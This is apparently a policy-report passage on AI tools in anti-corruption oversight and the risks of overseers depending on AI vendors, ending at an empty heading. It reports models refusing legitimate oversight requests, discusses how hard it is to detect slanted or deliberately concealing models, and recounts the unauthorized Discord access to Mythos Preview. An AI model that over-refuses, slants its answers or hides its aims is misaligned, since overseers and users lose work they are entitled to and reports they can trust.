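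Police who concentrate on a few suspects can learn more about them than a screening program that covers every member of Congress but has little more than receipts to check. In December 2025, Brazil's federal police were investigating whether two members of Congress had diverted money from their expense allowances through a car rental company. According to Correio Braziliense (2025), the company had received about R$406,000 (roughly US$80,000) from the two over four years. Investigators found that it had only five vehicles and did not operate at its declared address. These are allegations, but they show what screening receipts could miss. Each politician paid the company an average of about R$4,000 a month, which might look normal until somebody added up the payments or checked the address.

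### Brazil's procurement robot

Brazil's comptroller, the CGU, is part of the executive branch it audits. It has about 1,157 audit staff and faces some 500 new tender notices a day. *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes the system the CGU built to screen them. Alice downloads the notices and runs 37 automated tests. Some search the text for clauses that shut out competitors, such as a specification that only one supplier could meet. Others check bidders against government databases, including lists of banned companies, or compare prices with what agencies paid before. Alice emails its alerts to auditors and procurement officials, and opens an audit task for the most serious ones. An auditor then confirms or dismisses the suspicion.

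An audit that starts from an Alice alert can take as little as 8 days, while a conventional one averages 400. These figures compare Alice's best case with an average, and checking one tender is probably a smaller job than a conventional audit. Speed is still valuable because an auditor who acts within days can stop a purchase before the agency pays.

Alice analysed 190,923 purchases in 2023, which led to 203 audits of purchases worth R$27 billion, according to OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice*. In 2024 it analysed 118,069 purchases and auditors began 206 audits, according to the procurement website Nova Lei Licitação. The number of audits hardly changed even though the number of purchases it analysed fell by more than a third, which suggests that auditors' time limits the number of audits, rather than a shortage of alerts.

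The billions are the value of what auditors examined, not money saved. The comptroller's journal, published by CGU, puts the value of all tenders that received alerts from 2019 to 2023 at R$11.7 billion. That is less than half of the OECD page's figure for audits in 2023 alone, so the two figures must measure different things.

Alice mostly helps the executive branch police itself. At the end of 2024, 86% of its users worked in the executive branch and 0.2% in the legislature. The federal audit court, which helps Congress oversee spending, provides the outside check. Odilla's *The Digitalisation of Anti-Corruption in Brazil* recounts that the comptroller's staff did not use Alice as its developers had expected, and the audit court then took the code and improved it.

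The audit court's (TCU's) results are easier to interpret. In one review of IT purchases, its auditors used Alice to help examine 95 tenders worth more than R$6 billion. After the auditors explained the risks to the agencies, officials revoked or suspended 26 of the tenders. TCU counts this as a saving of R$282.5 million. Menezes (2022) estimates that the court's work with Alice protected about R$291 million between 2017 and 2020. A suspension doesn't prove fraud, though, and an agency may correct the tender's faults and reissue it later.

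The audit court has since added language models. Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues explain in *ALICE360* that the new system reads item descriptions directly from tender documents because the data fields agencies fill in are inadequate. To check a price, it searches for similar past purchases, uses a language model to confirm that they are comparable, and calculates whether the new price differs too much from theirs. If it finds fewer than three comparable items, it reports the result as inconclusive.

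In a pilot, Alice 360 had a precision of 94.1% in finding the right items for comparison. That figure does not measure whether the purchases it flagged were overpriced. If a hospital paid double for a medicine because it needed same-day delivery, the system could match the medicine correctly and still raise a false alarm.

Mendonça and colleagues estimate that the system could monitor R$591 billion of purchases a year and prioritise R$133 billion of them, still over a fifth of the total. The court's presentation, SAI Brazil's *ALICE 360 V2.0* (2025), uses a figure of 20 investigations a month per auditor. At that rate, if the system flagged a fifth of the 13,000 purchases that the comptroller sees each month, 130 auditors would have to work full time on following up the flags.

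### Volunteers and politicians' lunches

Operação Serenata de Amor ("Operation Love Serenade") began in 2016, when three friends raised money from 1,286 donors to build a bot called Rosie. Rosie checks the claims that members of Brazil's lower house file for meals, fuel and other expenses. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) follows what happened to Rosie's findings.

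In January 2017 volunteers spent five days checking Rosie's flags by hand. They then questioned 971 reimbursements in 587 information requests to the lower house. The requests overloaded the small department that handles the claims, and it began sending a standard reply telling the group to contact the politicians. The volunteers received 62 answers. They turned to the audit court and the prosecutors, but an official procedure required a loss above R$10,000 or R$76,000, depending on the case, and few lunch claims were that large.

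One of the founders then set up a Twitter account where Rosie named the politicians, and some repaid money. One returned R$727 for 13 meals he had claimed in one day. Rosie has flagged more than 8,000 suspicious reimbursements since 2016, according to Rights CoLab's *Operação Serenata de Amor*. Slides by Irio, one of the founders, put the amount questioned at €800,600 and the amount returned at €12,600, or less than 2%.

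Rosie has not posted since November 2022. Twitter had earlier blocked the account under its rules on automation, and after it came back it could not tag politicians, so fewer people responded. The project's remaining supporters have moved on to other work, including a searchable collection of municipal gazettes.

Another group, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), examines the same expenses and has achieved more. By its own count, politicians have repaid over R$6.2 million after its volunteers spotted irregular spending. Some were convicted and one went to prison. OPS also uses bots, but people do much of the checking and have visited suppliers' addresses to see whether the companies exist. An official at the audit court advised its founder to submit many cases at once, because the court would probably shelve a single one. He submitted 20, and a national television programme named the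 politicians. OPS is older and also covers local politicians, so the two groups' totals aren't strictly comparable. Both groups could find suspicious receipts, but OPS seems to have been better at getting a response.

### Ukrainian building contracts

Transparency International Ukraine runs Dozorro, which monitors the tenders that Ukrainian agencies publish on the Prozorro procurement system. TI Ukraine's *DOZORRO Artificial Intelligence to Find Violations in ProZorro* (2018) announced software that would learn to identify tenders with a high risk of corruption. The savings Dozorro now reports come from more laborious work by its analysts, who compare the prices of concrete, pipes or windows in a builder's cost estimate with market prices and ask the agency to renegotiate.

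In July 2026 they reviewed 127 purchases, found possible violations in 72 and sent 63 requests to agencies and law enforcement, according to TI Ukraine (2026). Requests from earlier months prevented UAH 184 million of potentially wasteful spending that July, bringing the 2026 total to UAH 568 million (roughly $13 million).

Dozorro is fairly careful about what it takes credit for. In January its analysts calculated that materials for a new cancer centre in Kharkiv might be overpriced by UAH 144 million, and they asked the regional government to review the prices. The officials disagreed, but in June they cut the contract from UAH 3 billion to UAH 2.52 billion. The analysts checked that the prices they had questioned had fallen (steel pipes went from UAH 1,435 to UAH 254 a metre) and counted only UAH 144 million of the reduction. The officials might have renegotiated anyway. The July total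 also includes UAH 4.8 million that nobody has recovered. Dozorro counted it because police added its calculations to an open criminal case.

Over the year to November 2025, Dozorro found nearly UAH 2.5 billion in potential overpayments and prevented UAH 1.4 billion of inefficient spending, according to TI Ukraine's *DOZORRO Turns 9*. Some of the savings came from purchases it had flagged earlier, but the ratio of savings to potential overpayments is still far better than Serenata's. One likely reason is that Dozorro usually writes to an agency before it has paid, when it can still change the contract, whereas Serenata asked politicians to give money back.

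If an agency starts paying anyway, Dozorro can go to the authorities, though they don't always respond. In December 2025, prosecutors in Kyiv opened criminal proceedings over two such contracts, according to TI Ukraine's *UAH 239.7 Million in Savings*. In the town of Khotyn, law enforcement never answered Dozorro, but the town later ended the contract and avoided UAH 4.1 million in unnecessary spending (TI Ukraine's *DOZORRO Saved UAH 186 Million for the Budget* (2026)).

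### The US Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (March 2026) lists a tool that uses a language model to search and summarise audits of organisations that spend federal grants, and to predict where problems are likely. Another tool sorts large volumes of public comments by theme. A person must review anything AI writes for an audit, and the text must rest on sources that others can verify. GAO's *AI Strategy* (August 2026) also covers training staff and building secure data systems.

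GAO also audits other agencies' AI, and it can see more than the public can. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found that the IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025. The public list left out 65 of them, more than half, because the IRS did not have to report uses that were too sensitive or still in research.

It can also test the executive's claims about its own results. By July 2026, the cost-cutting body DOGE had posted $110 billion in claimed savings from cancelled contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the estimates were wrong or lacked evidence, and that DOGE had not followed its stated method.

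Examining an AI model takes rarer skills than checking a list. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, told Congress that GAO's Innovation Lab employs data scientists and people who have developed AI models elsewhere, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Looking to Modernize Audits, Databases With AI*. Auditing AI used in national security is harder still, and Forethought wants GAO to have more capacity to do it. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not when the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and extra staff would not change that.

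GAO's independence is also in question. In November 2026 the Senate held a hearing on Eric Ueland, a senior White House budget official and the president's nominee to lead GAO for a 15-year term. FedScoop reported that Ueland promised to be impartial, but that Democrats criticised the selection process and his ties to the budget director, Russell Vought. GAO has to audit Vought's office. A leader who avoided difficult subjects could damage GAO's oversight more than a shortage of AI tools would.

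### Tracking the government's own AI

Campaign groups have no right to an agency's internal list of AI systems, so they work from procurement notices, records requests and press reports. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026) sorts such information by department. One entry describes a tool that DOGE used to choose which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth $35,000.

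Procurement data can show how quickly an agency's purchases are growing. The tracker cites a Guardian report that the two main US immigration enforcement agencies increased their surveillance technology contracts from $310 million in 2025 to $513 million in 2026. A contract lists the vendor and the price, but it may not show whom the software flags or what officers do next.

Records requests can fill that gap if the agency complies. The housing department withheld more than 100 documents about how DOGE used AI to choose rules and contracts to cancel. Its reasons included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input", neither of which is an exemption in the law.

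The Revolving Door Project's tracker mostly summarises other people's journalism, so it repeats their mistakes and omits whatever they missed. The project also looks for AI that replaces federal workers or undermines transparency and due process. The tracker is therefore a good source of leads for an auditor or a reporter, but it can't be used to calculate how often government AI goes wrong.

Forethought proposes a dedicated organisation that would work from original documents. It would first decide what to watch, with power concentration in mind. Software would then track executive orders, agency directives, emergency declarations, purchases and decisions to reclassify information. Staff would systematically request procurement records, deployment decisions and usage logs, and publish the most important findings. This work could start without a new law. Forethought is mainly unsure how much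 difference the organisation would make, since the most dangerous uses may be classified. The organisation would also have to limit its requests, or it could overwhelm a records office as Serenata did.

### Closed data and unpaid volunteers

Rosie's developers wanted to check whether the companies on politicians' receipts were genuine. Brazil's tax agency said its company data was already public, but its website showed only one company at a time, behind a test designed to block bots. The whole database would cost more than R$500,000, so volunteers built their own tool to get the data. A project in the city of Feira de Santana, inspired by Serenata, won awards and foreign funding but closed in 2023 after struggling to get data that the law said should be open. Official auditors cannot monitor everything either. Ukraine's State Audit Service cannot monitor purchases through the Prozorro Market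 catalogue or under defence framework agreements, which make up 12.4% of the value on Prozorro, according to TI Ukraine's *Public Procurement 2025*.

Money is just as scarce. In July 2021, Serenata's 155 monthly donors covered 62% of the R$4,500 it needed to keep going, and the founder of OPS had sold an apartment to support his project. Dozorro pays analysts with funding from the European Union and Britain, but that funding could end when the donors' priorities change.

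Better AI would lower some of these costs. Rosie sometimes stopped because nobody was maintaining it, and a current coding agent could probably do much of the maintenance. But it would not replace the people who press for a response. Odilla cites an experiment with a Brazilian app that let citizens report delays in building schools and nurseries. The app did not improve project delivery. A study of a related project concluded that organised local groups cost more than an app anyone could download, but were more likely to bring about change.

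## What happens when overseers depend on the companies they oversee

Serenata and Dozorro depend on donors, who can stop funding them. An institution that relies on AI also depends on a vendor, which may be a company it has a duty to scrutinize. Congressional staff use chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI while members debate how to regulate AI. Reporters investigate these companies, and judges hear lawsuits against them.

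Dependence on AI vendors could weaken oversight through prices, service interruptions and what vendors learn from overseers' questions. Models could also refuse overseers' requests or give slanted answers, and staff could slowly lose their skills. The executive branch can also use some of these means to weaken oversight, because it regulates the vendors and buys from them.

### Nominal prices and the bills that follow

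In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the whole executive branch for $1 per agency for a year (OpenAI, *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). Days later the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced a deal with Anthropic that offered Claude at the same price to all three branches of government, although Congress and the courts each had to approve it for their own use first (GSA, 2025). GSA promised "frontier models", but the reseller, Carahsoft, limited the offer to Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller models (Carahsoft, *OneGov Initiative*).

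Most of these prices ended in the autumn of 2026. Under a new agreement GSA announced in September, all three branches and state and local governments get 50% off ChatGPT for 27 months from 1 October. A 40% discount replaced Claude's $1 price (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google is keeping its price of $0.47 per agency until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

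The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so an overseer's bill would depend partly on how much material the people it oversees send. Suppose a department sends a committee a million pages, and staff have a model read them 20 times, once for each question they want to answer. At 700 tokens a page and a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, that costs $70,000, or $35,000 with a 50% discount. If the department adds a million irrelevant pages, the bill doubles, and it doubles again when the discount ends. A cheap classifier could remove most of the irrelevant pages first, if the committee employs somebody who can run one.

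Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argues that nominal prices make a purchase look low-risk while the real costs arrive later, after staff have built their work around the product. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Charging a nominal price at first is an ordinary commercial tactic. A vendor that threatened to raise a committee's price during an inquiry would take a big risk, because the committee could ask about the threat at a hearing.

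Newsrooms that take money from AI companies depend on it to different degrees. OpenAI's 2024 licensing deal with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products, according to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. News Corp could afford to lose that income, since it comes to about $50 million a year and the company's annual revenue is around $10 billion. Small newsrooms are more vulnerable. In 2023 OpenAI gave $5 million, plus up to $5 million in credits, to the American Journalism Project, which funds local news. A newsroom whose only data reporter is paid from such a grant has a reason to avoid upsetting the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. But a publisher can take money from one AI company and still challenge another, as The New York Times did when it licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while suing OpenAI.

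### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The executive can also cut off an overseer's access to AI, even in a dispute unrelated to oversight. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either.

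On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given an American company. He also said he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts both threats, which are hard to reconcile.

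On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reports that an official announced GSA had terminated the $1 agreement. A dispute over military uses of Claude thus ended an offer to Congress and the courts. The president's order covered only agencies, so the other branches could presumably still buy Claude themselves, but not at the negotiated price.

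Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the president's order. She wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor, but that the evidence suggested the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. GSA then restored Claude. In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation that Hegseth had made under another law, finding that he had not exceeded his authority (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One judge dissented (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By late October, civilian agencies could buy Claude at a discount, but Anthropic was still in a dispute with the Pentagon.

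Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of critical AI. Overseers have reason to share this worry, since a court wouldn't want a vendor deciding which lawful questions it may ask an AI.

Claude was also not among the chatbots the Senate approved in March 2026. The memo that 404 Media published gives no reason for leaving it out. Senate officials may have wanted to avoid a company the president had just attacked, or they may not have finished assessing its product. The House has approved Claude, according to The Washington Post.

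### Nineteen days without the newest models

The export controls of June 2026 affected customers more directly. They banned foreign users, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone for nineteen days. De Mooy writes that customers learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical vendor, with no published criteria and no defined way to restore access. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration's control over AI, accepts that the administration's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But even a justified shutdown can make an overseer miss a deadline. An audit office with 30 days to review an emergency spending plan would have lost nearly two-thirds of that time, unless it had already tested its work on an older model or a competitor's.

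Neither the February order nor the June controls targeted an oversight institution. A government could hamper one more quietly by denying it early access to new models.

### What a vendor can learn from questions

A committee's prompts can reveal whom it suspects, which documents it has and what it plans to ask. Suppose staff investigating OpenAI upload a whistleblower's memo to ChatGPT and ask which executives to question first. If anyone at OpenAI could read the conversation, the company's lawyers could prepare those executives and might identify the whistleblower.

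Vendors promise some protection. OpenAI says it does not train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' prompts or the answers they get. According to the Senate's memo, whatever staff share with Copilot stays in Microsoft's government cloud. But a company can keep a promise not to train on conversations and still let employees read them. Anthropic's reports on misuse describe in detail what hostile users asked Claude to do, so the company can evidently examine some conversations on its commercial service. This access helps Anthropic catch spies, and it is not evidence that any vendor reads an overseer's questions to protect itself.

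Outside checks on these promises can be weak. Companies that sell cloud products pay the assessors who examine whether those products meet federal security standards. According to a former government reviewer cited by ProPublica, two assessment firms recommended a Microsoft product that they had been unable to vet fully. One of the firms denied this.

The Defense Department has much better protection from AI vendors than Congress does. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The committees that oversee the military mostly rely on the vendor's word that their questions will stay private.

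### Requests that a model refuses

One congressional aide showed The Washington Post a reply in which Copilot refused to create content that "criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups".

It is unclear whether Microsoft or the House chose this restriction. The restriction is defensible, since taxpayers pay for Copilot and may not want it to write attacks on politicians. But oversight often requires criticism. Copilot might refuse an aide's request for a paragraph accusing the energy secretary of misleading Congress, yet agree to make a table of the secretary's statements beside the documents that contradict them. The restriction formally applies to both parties equally, but it hinders the party that wants to attack the government's record more than the one defending it.

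Refusals can also come from safety rules that don't suit a customer's work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the company had acted maliciously or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. A small charity with the same problem might struggle to get a response from the company.

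Big customers can also negotiate looser rules in advance. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Defense Department had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy and permitted offensive cyber operations. An inspector checking whether one of those operations broke the law might need to analyse its attack code, but a commercial model could refuse to help. The company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had a similar problem and turned to a Chinese model.

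### Slanted answers

A vendor could train a model to describe the vendor's conduct favourably, and a government could press vendors to make their models kinder to officials. The second possibility already has some basis in policy. President Trump has issued an order against "woke AI", and the General Services Administration (GSA) has drafted a contract clause with "unbiased AI principles". Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia are among the companies that objected to parts of the clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

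Such terms could reach Congress and the courts, which can buy ChatGPT under a new GSA agreement that includes the agency's own AI terms and conditions. GSA says these terms help safeguard government data, which is a good reason to have them. But GSA is part of the executive branch, and a future version of the terms could also influence a model's answers about the executive. O'Keefe thinks it would be unwise for Congress to depend on executive bodies for information about AI, and names GSA's AI platform, USAi, as one of them.

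Detecting slant takes a lot of work, especially when a model leaves something out. Suppose a model omits a damaging fact from 5% of its answers about most companies, but from 10% of its answers about its own developer. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, an institution would have to ask about 430 questions about the developer and 430 about other companies, and know the right answer to all of them. With less work, it could put important questions to models from two vendors and investigate where the answers disagree. This would miss any bias the two models share, and a model that deliberately concealed its aims would be even harder to catch.

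### Losing the ability to work without AI

Tillipman argues that agencies are more likely to get stuck with a vendor because staff dislike changing their habits than for technical reasons. She said she would weep if she had to destroy her Claude account, with all its projects. Taking a tool away can also lead staff to use worse ones. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

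The February order tested how hard it is to switch. The health department told staff to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, which suggests it had no complete list. Trade groups for government contractors reported workflows in disarray. But one company that served the Food and Drug Administration simply moved from Claude to a competitor's model.

Staff judgement is harder to replace than software. A law clerk who has only ever read summaries of long records may not notice when a summary leaves out an important page. This effect is possible but has not been measured in courts or legislatures. Offices could test for it by having staff handle one case in twenty without AI, so that a supervisor could see whether they were getting slower or missing more.

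### Is AI different from other purchases?

Oversight institutions have long done business with the companies they oversee. The House used Microsoft software long before it bought Copilot, courts pay for commercial legal databases, and newspapers sell advertising to companies they investigate. These ties create conflicts of interest, which institutions manage with purchasing rules and by separating reporters from advertising staff. If Congress can investigate Microsoft while drafting its questions in Word, it could presumably do so while drafting them with Copilot.

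The comparison works best for the products that influence decisions least. Microsoft Word does not determine which 900 of 200,000 pages a judge reads, or block a sentence about a senator. Legal databases are a closer match, because the order of their search results affects which cases a judge sees. But a database provides the full text of each case, and the opposing lawyer can search a different database. People too busy to read the documents will rely on a model's summary instead, and the vendor can change the model's behavior while keeping the same product name.

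AI is in one respect easier to replace than older software. Instructions in ordinary English will more or less work on any vendor's model, whereas moving years of records to a new database can take months.

### Ways to become less dependent

| Remedy | Capability | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | Best available | Extra testing and training | Protects against one vendor's failure, but not against an order covering all of them |
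| Contract guarantees | Best available | Little money, but needs bargaining power | Can limit price rises and access to prompts, but cannot bind the government |
| Private hosting of a closed model | Close to the best, until the model ages | High | Hides prompts, and the vendor may be unable to switch the model off |
| Open-weight model | Lower on hard tasks | Hardware and skilled staff | Nobody can take it back, but it keeps any slant from its training |
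| Publicly built model | Probably the lowest | Highest | Free of AI companies, but dependent on whoever funds it |

Using *several vendors* is the easiest remedy, and the Senate already has three. Suppose each vendor independently has a 5% chance of a long interruption in a given year, and there is a 2% chance that the government restricts all of them at once. An institution with one vendor then has about a 7% chance of losing its service. With two vendors, the chance of losing both is about 2.2%. A third reduces the risk only to about 2%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the government restricting every vendor.

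A contract can fix the renewal price, require notice before the vendor withdraws a model, and forbid the vendor's employees to read prompts, but no contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June. Tillipman advises agencies to secure such terms before they become dependent on a vendor, and to build the capacity to stop using it.

*Private hosting* addresses more of the problems at once. The Defense Department's arrangement shows that a vendor can supply a closed model it can neither monitor nor switch off. A court with such a model might even have been able to keep using it in June, because the court knows which of its employees are foreign nationals. But the department's agreement, worth up to $200 million, gave it bargaining power, whereas the Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for its whole AI platform. Courts, legislatures and audit offices might get better terms if they negotiated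 together.

Overseers who use open-weight models give up some capability, and how much depends on the task. Judging by Anthropic's geolocation test, a reporter who switched from Claude Mythos 5 to the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 would get over a quarter fewer answers within 1 km of the right spot, and the median error would be about eight times as large.

Other tasks need much less capability. Cormack and Grossman's classifier ran on an ordinary computer and roughly matched a language model at sorting legal documents. The Pakistani districts that resolved more cases had a chatbot running on GPT-4 models, which are far weaker than the best open-weight models of late 2026. Using a weaker model would matter most to an overseer that has to outthink a ministry using a frontier model, for example when looking for loopholes in a spending law.

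An open-weight model can also reflect another government's preferences. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a newsroom should test a Chinese model carefully before using it to investigate the surveillance of Uyghur journalists. In the United States, a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) might exclude open-source AI from federal contracts, which could make it harder for overseers to buy it through GSA.

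*Publicly built models* would let outsiders examine how a model came to behave as it does. Swiss universities released one, Apertus, in September 2025, along with its training data and code. Building a model that matches the frontier would cost far more than any oversight institution can spend, and if the executive controlled the budget, the institution would depend on the executive instead of a company. A legislature could more realistically fund shared computers on which courts, auditors and its own committees could run open-weight models.

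Most institutions could combine these remedies. They could use a frontier model for public documents and an open-weight model on their own machines for sealed files and confidential sources. Once or twice a year, staff could work for a day without the frontier model to find out which tasks they can't do without it.

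## How wider access adds misuse risk, and how vetting and tiers limit it

An oversight institution that uses several vendors, or runs models on its own machines, also creates more accounts and model copies for somebody to steal. Theft matters most with models that can find new ways to break into computers, and with models that developers have not released.

### Sharing with no one, one actor, several or everyone

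Forethought's 2025 report on coups weighs the risk that whoever holds a capability uses it to seize power (coup risk) against the risk that the capability reaches terrorists or foreign adversaries (proliferation risk).

If only one actor has a dangerous capability, such as a president or the head of an AI company, the risk of a coup is very high, and Forethought strongly advises against this. Giving everyone the capability prevents a monopoly but also gives it to terrorists. Sharing it with several trusted actors is a compromise, since they can use it to resist one another and there are few enough of them to vet. Forethought also says developers can make most capabilities public with negligible risk.

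Withholding a capability from everyone works only if nobody can get around the guardrails. If a company trains its model to refuse all requests to design weapons, an executive who can have that refusal removed becomes the only person with the capability, perhaps without anyone else knowing. Forethought therefore calls for security that holds even against a company's most senior staff, and a team that tries to break it.

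The comparison does not settle how many trusted actors should have access. Each one adds roughly the same chance of a leak, but a second independent actor ends a monopoly, while the fiftieth adds little protection against a coup. Independence therefore matters more than numbers. A hundred companies that all rely on government contracts might resist a president less than five institutions with different loyalties would.

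### What overseers need from each capability

Forethought would require government supervision of any private research into military capabilities that could enable a coup. It wants both the legislature and the executive to oversee the government's own research and any drone factory that could quickly switch to making weapons. A defence committee doing this work has to know what a system can do and who can order its use. It would learn both through inspection access, and does not need a model that designs weapons.

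Cyber capabilities are harder to separate into defensive and offensive uses, because defenders and attackers need to find the same flaws. Forethought recommends that several people, helped by AI, review early use. It also lists the bodies that oversee AI developers among those whose systems need protecting first. A committee investigating an AI company would qualify, since a hacker who got into the committee's files could identify whistleblowers. But its security staff could run the security tests, so most of its investigators would not need to use the hacking model. People whose evidence is itself code, such as a reporter examining spyware found on a source's phone, would need to use it themselves.

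*AI research* capabilities could let a company executive build models that are secretly loyal to him. Auditors looking for such loyalties need equally good tools, so Forethought favors sharing these capabilities with them. A court hearing a case about such a model could rely on an expert witness who has this access.

Most overseers mainly need the legal and analytical skills that Forethought groups under *strategy* and would usually make public. A developer that wants to share these skills without also sharing hacking skills has to block part of a general-purpose model. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passes risky questions to an older, weaker model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic told users about the switch except when it suspected them of distillation (training a smaller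 model on a larger one's answers). Researchers objected, and two days after the release Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. An audit office using such a model to test an agency's AI system would need to know about any switch, because it might otherwise take the weaker model's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there was none.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and abuse by the institution

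The risk that somebody steals an account grows with the number of accounts. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of compromise per year, independently of the others. With *n* accounts, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

The table also shows the result if better security, such as a physical key for signing in, cut the yearly chance per account to 0.01%. Both rates are invented.

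| Accounts | At 0.1% per account | At 0.01% per account |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 535, one for each member of Congress | 41% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

If accounts were equally risky and independent of each other, making each one ten times harder to compromise would allow about ten times as many at the same total risk. In practice, foreign spies have more reason to target a senator than a bank's software tester, and an attacker who breaks into a shared sign-in system could get every account at once.

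How much the added risk matters also depends on how many people already have access. If 5,000 people at technology companies have accounts, the calculation predicts five compromises a year, and adding all of Congress raises that to about five and a half. It would be odd to exclude legislators for fear of leaks after giving access to that many company employees.

A drawback of private hosting is that a thief who copies the model's weights can keep using the model, whereas a stolen account works only until somebody closes it. One answer is for institutions to host privately only models that would do little harm if stolen, and to use the most dangerous ones through accounts that the developer can close.

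*Insiders* already have permission to sign in, so a physical key does not stop them. A court clerk could use the court's account to break into a former partner's email. Limiting the clerk to a model that refuses hacking requests would prevent most such misuse. A second person could approve each session for the few staff who need a model with fewer refusals.

An institution can also abuse AI as a matter of policy. Journalists at the British tabloid News of the World hacked into people's voicemail, including a murdered schoolgirl's, to get stories, and the paper closed in 2011 after the scandal. A committee chair could have a model search public records for embarrassing facts about opponents' families. Software that looks for hacking would not detect this, because the records are public and the chair approved the search. Stronger sign-in rules would help less than giving the minority party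 the same model and letting a bipartisan ethics committee see the logs if members complain.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not plan to release it to the public, because it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

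By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each new member had to meet security requirements before joining, and that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm is a sensible basis for deciding whose software to fix first, but few courts or newspapers would qualify on that basis.

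Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that the initial group included companies that profit from AI's growth but no AI accountability organisation, civil society group or labour union. Scorah and Petras run an alliance of accountability groups, so they have a stake in who gets invited. They also concede that one could see Mythos as a security problem that called for a security response. Much of what they want would not require a Mythos account. A watchdog could join the briefings, question Anthropic's choice of partners and raise the effects on elections or workers without being able to hack anything.

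Restricting the model did not keep it entirely within the chosen group. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. According to The Next Web, they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that they had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and said it had no evidence that the access went any further.

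It is less clear how they did it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Both accounts could be true. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

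David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His argument fits the table above but doesn't fit this case well. The group reportedly got in through a contractor for Anthropic, so the same breach could have happened even if Anthropic had admitted no partners. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access two weeks later, so faster detection might have helped more than a shorter list of partners.

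### OpenAI's entry rules

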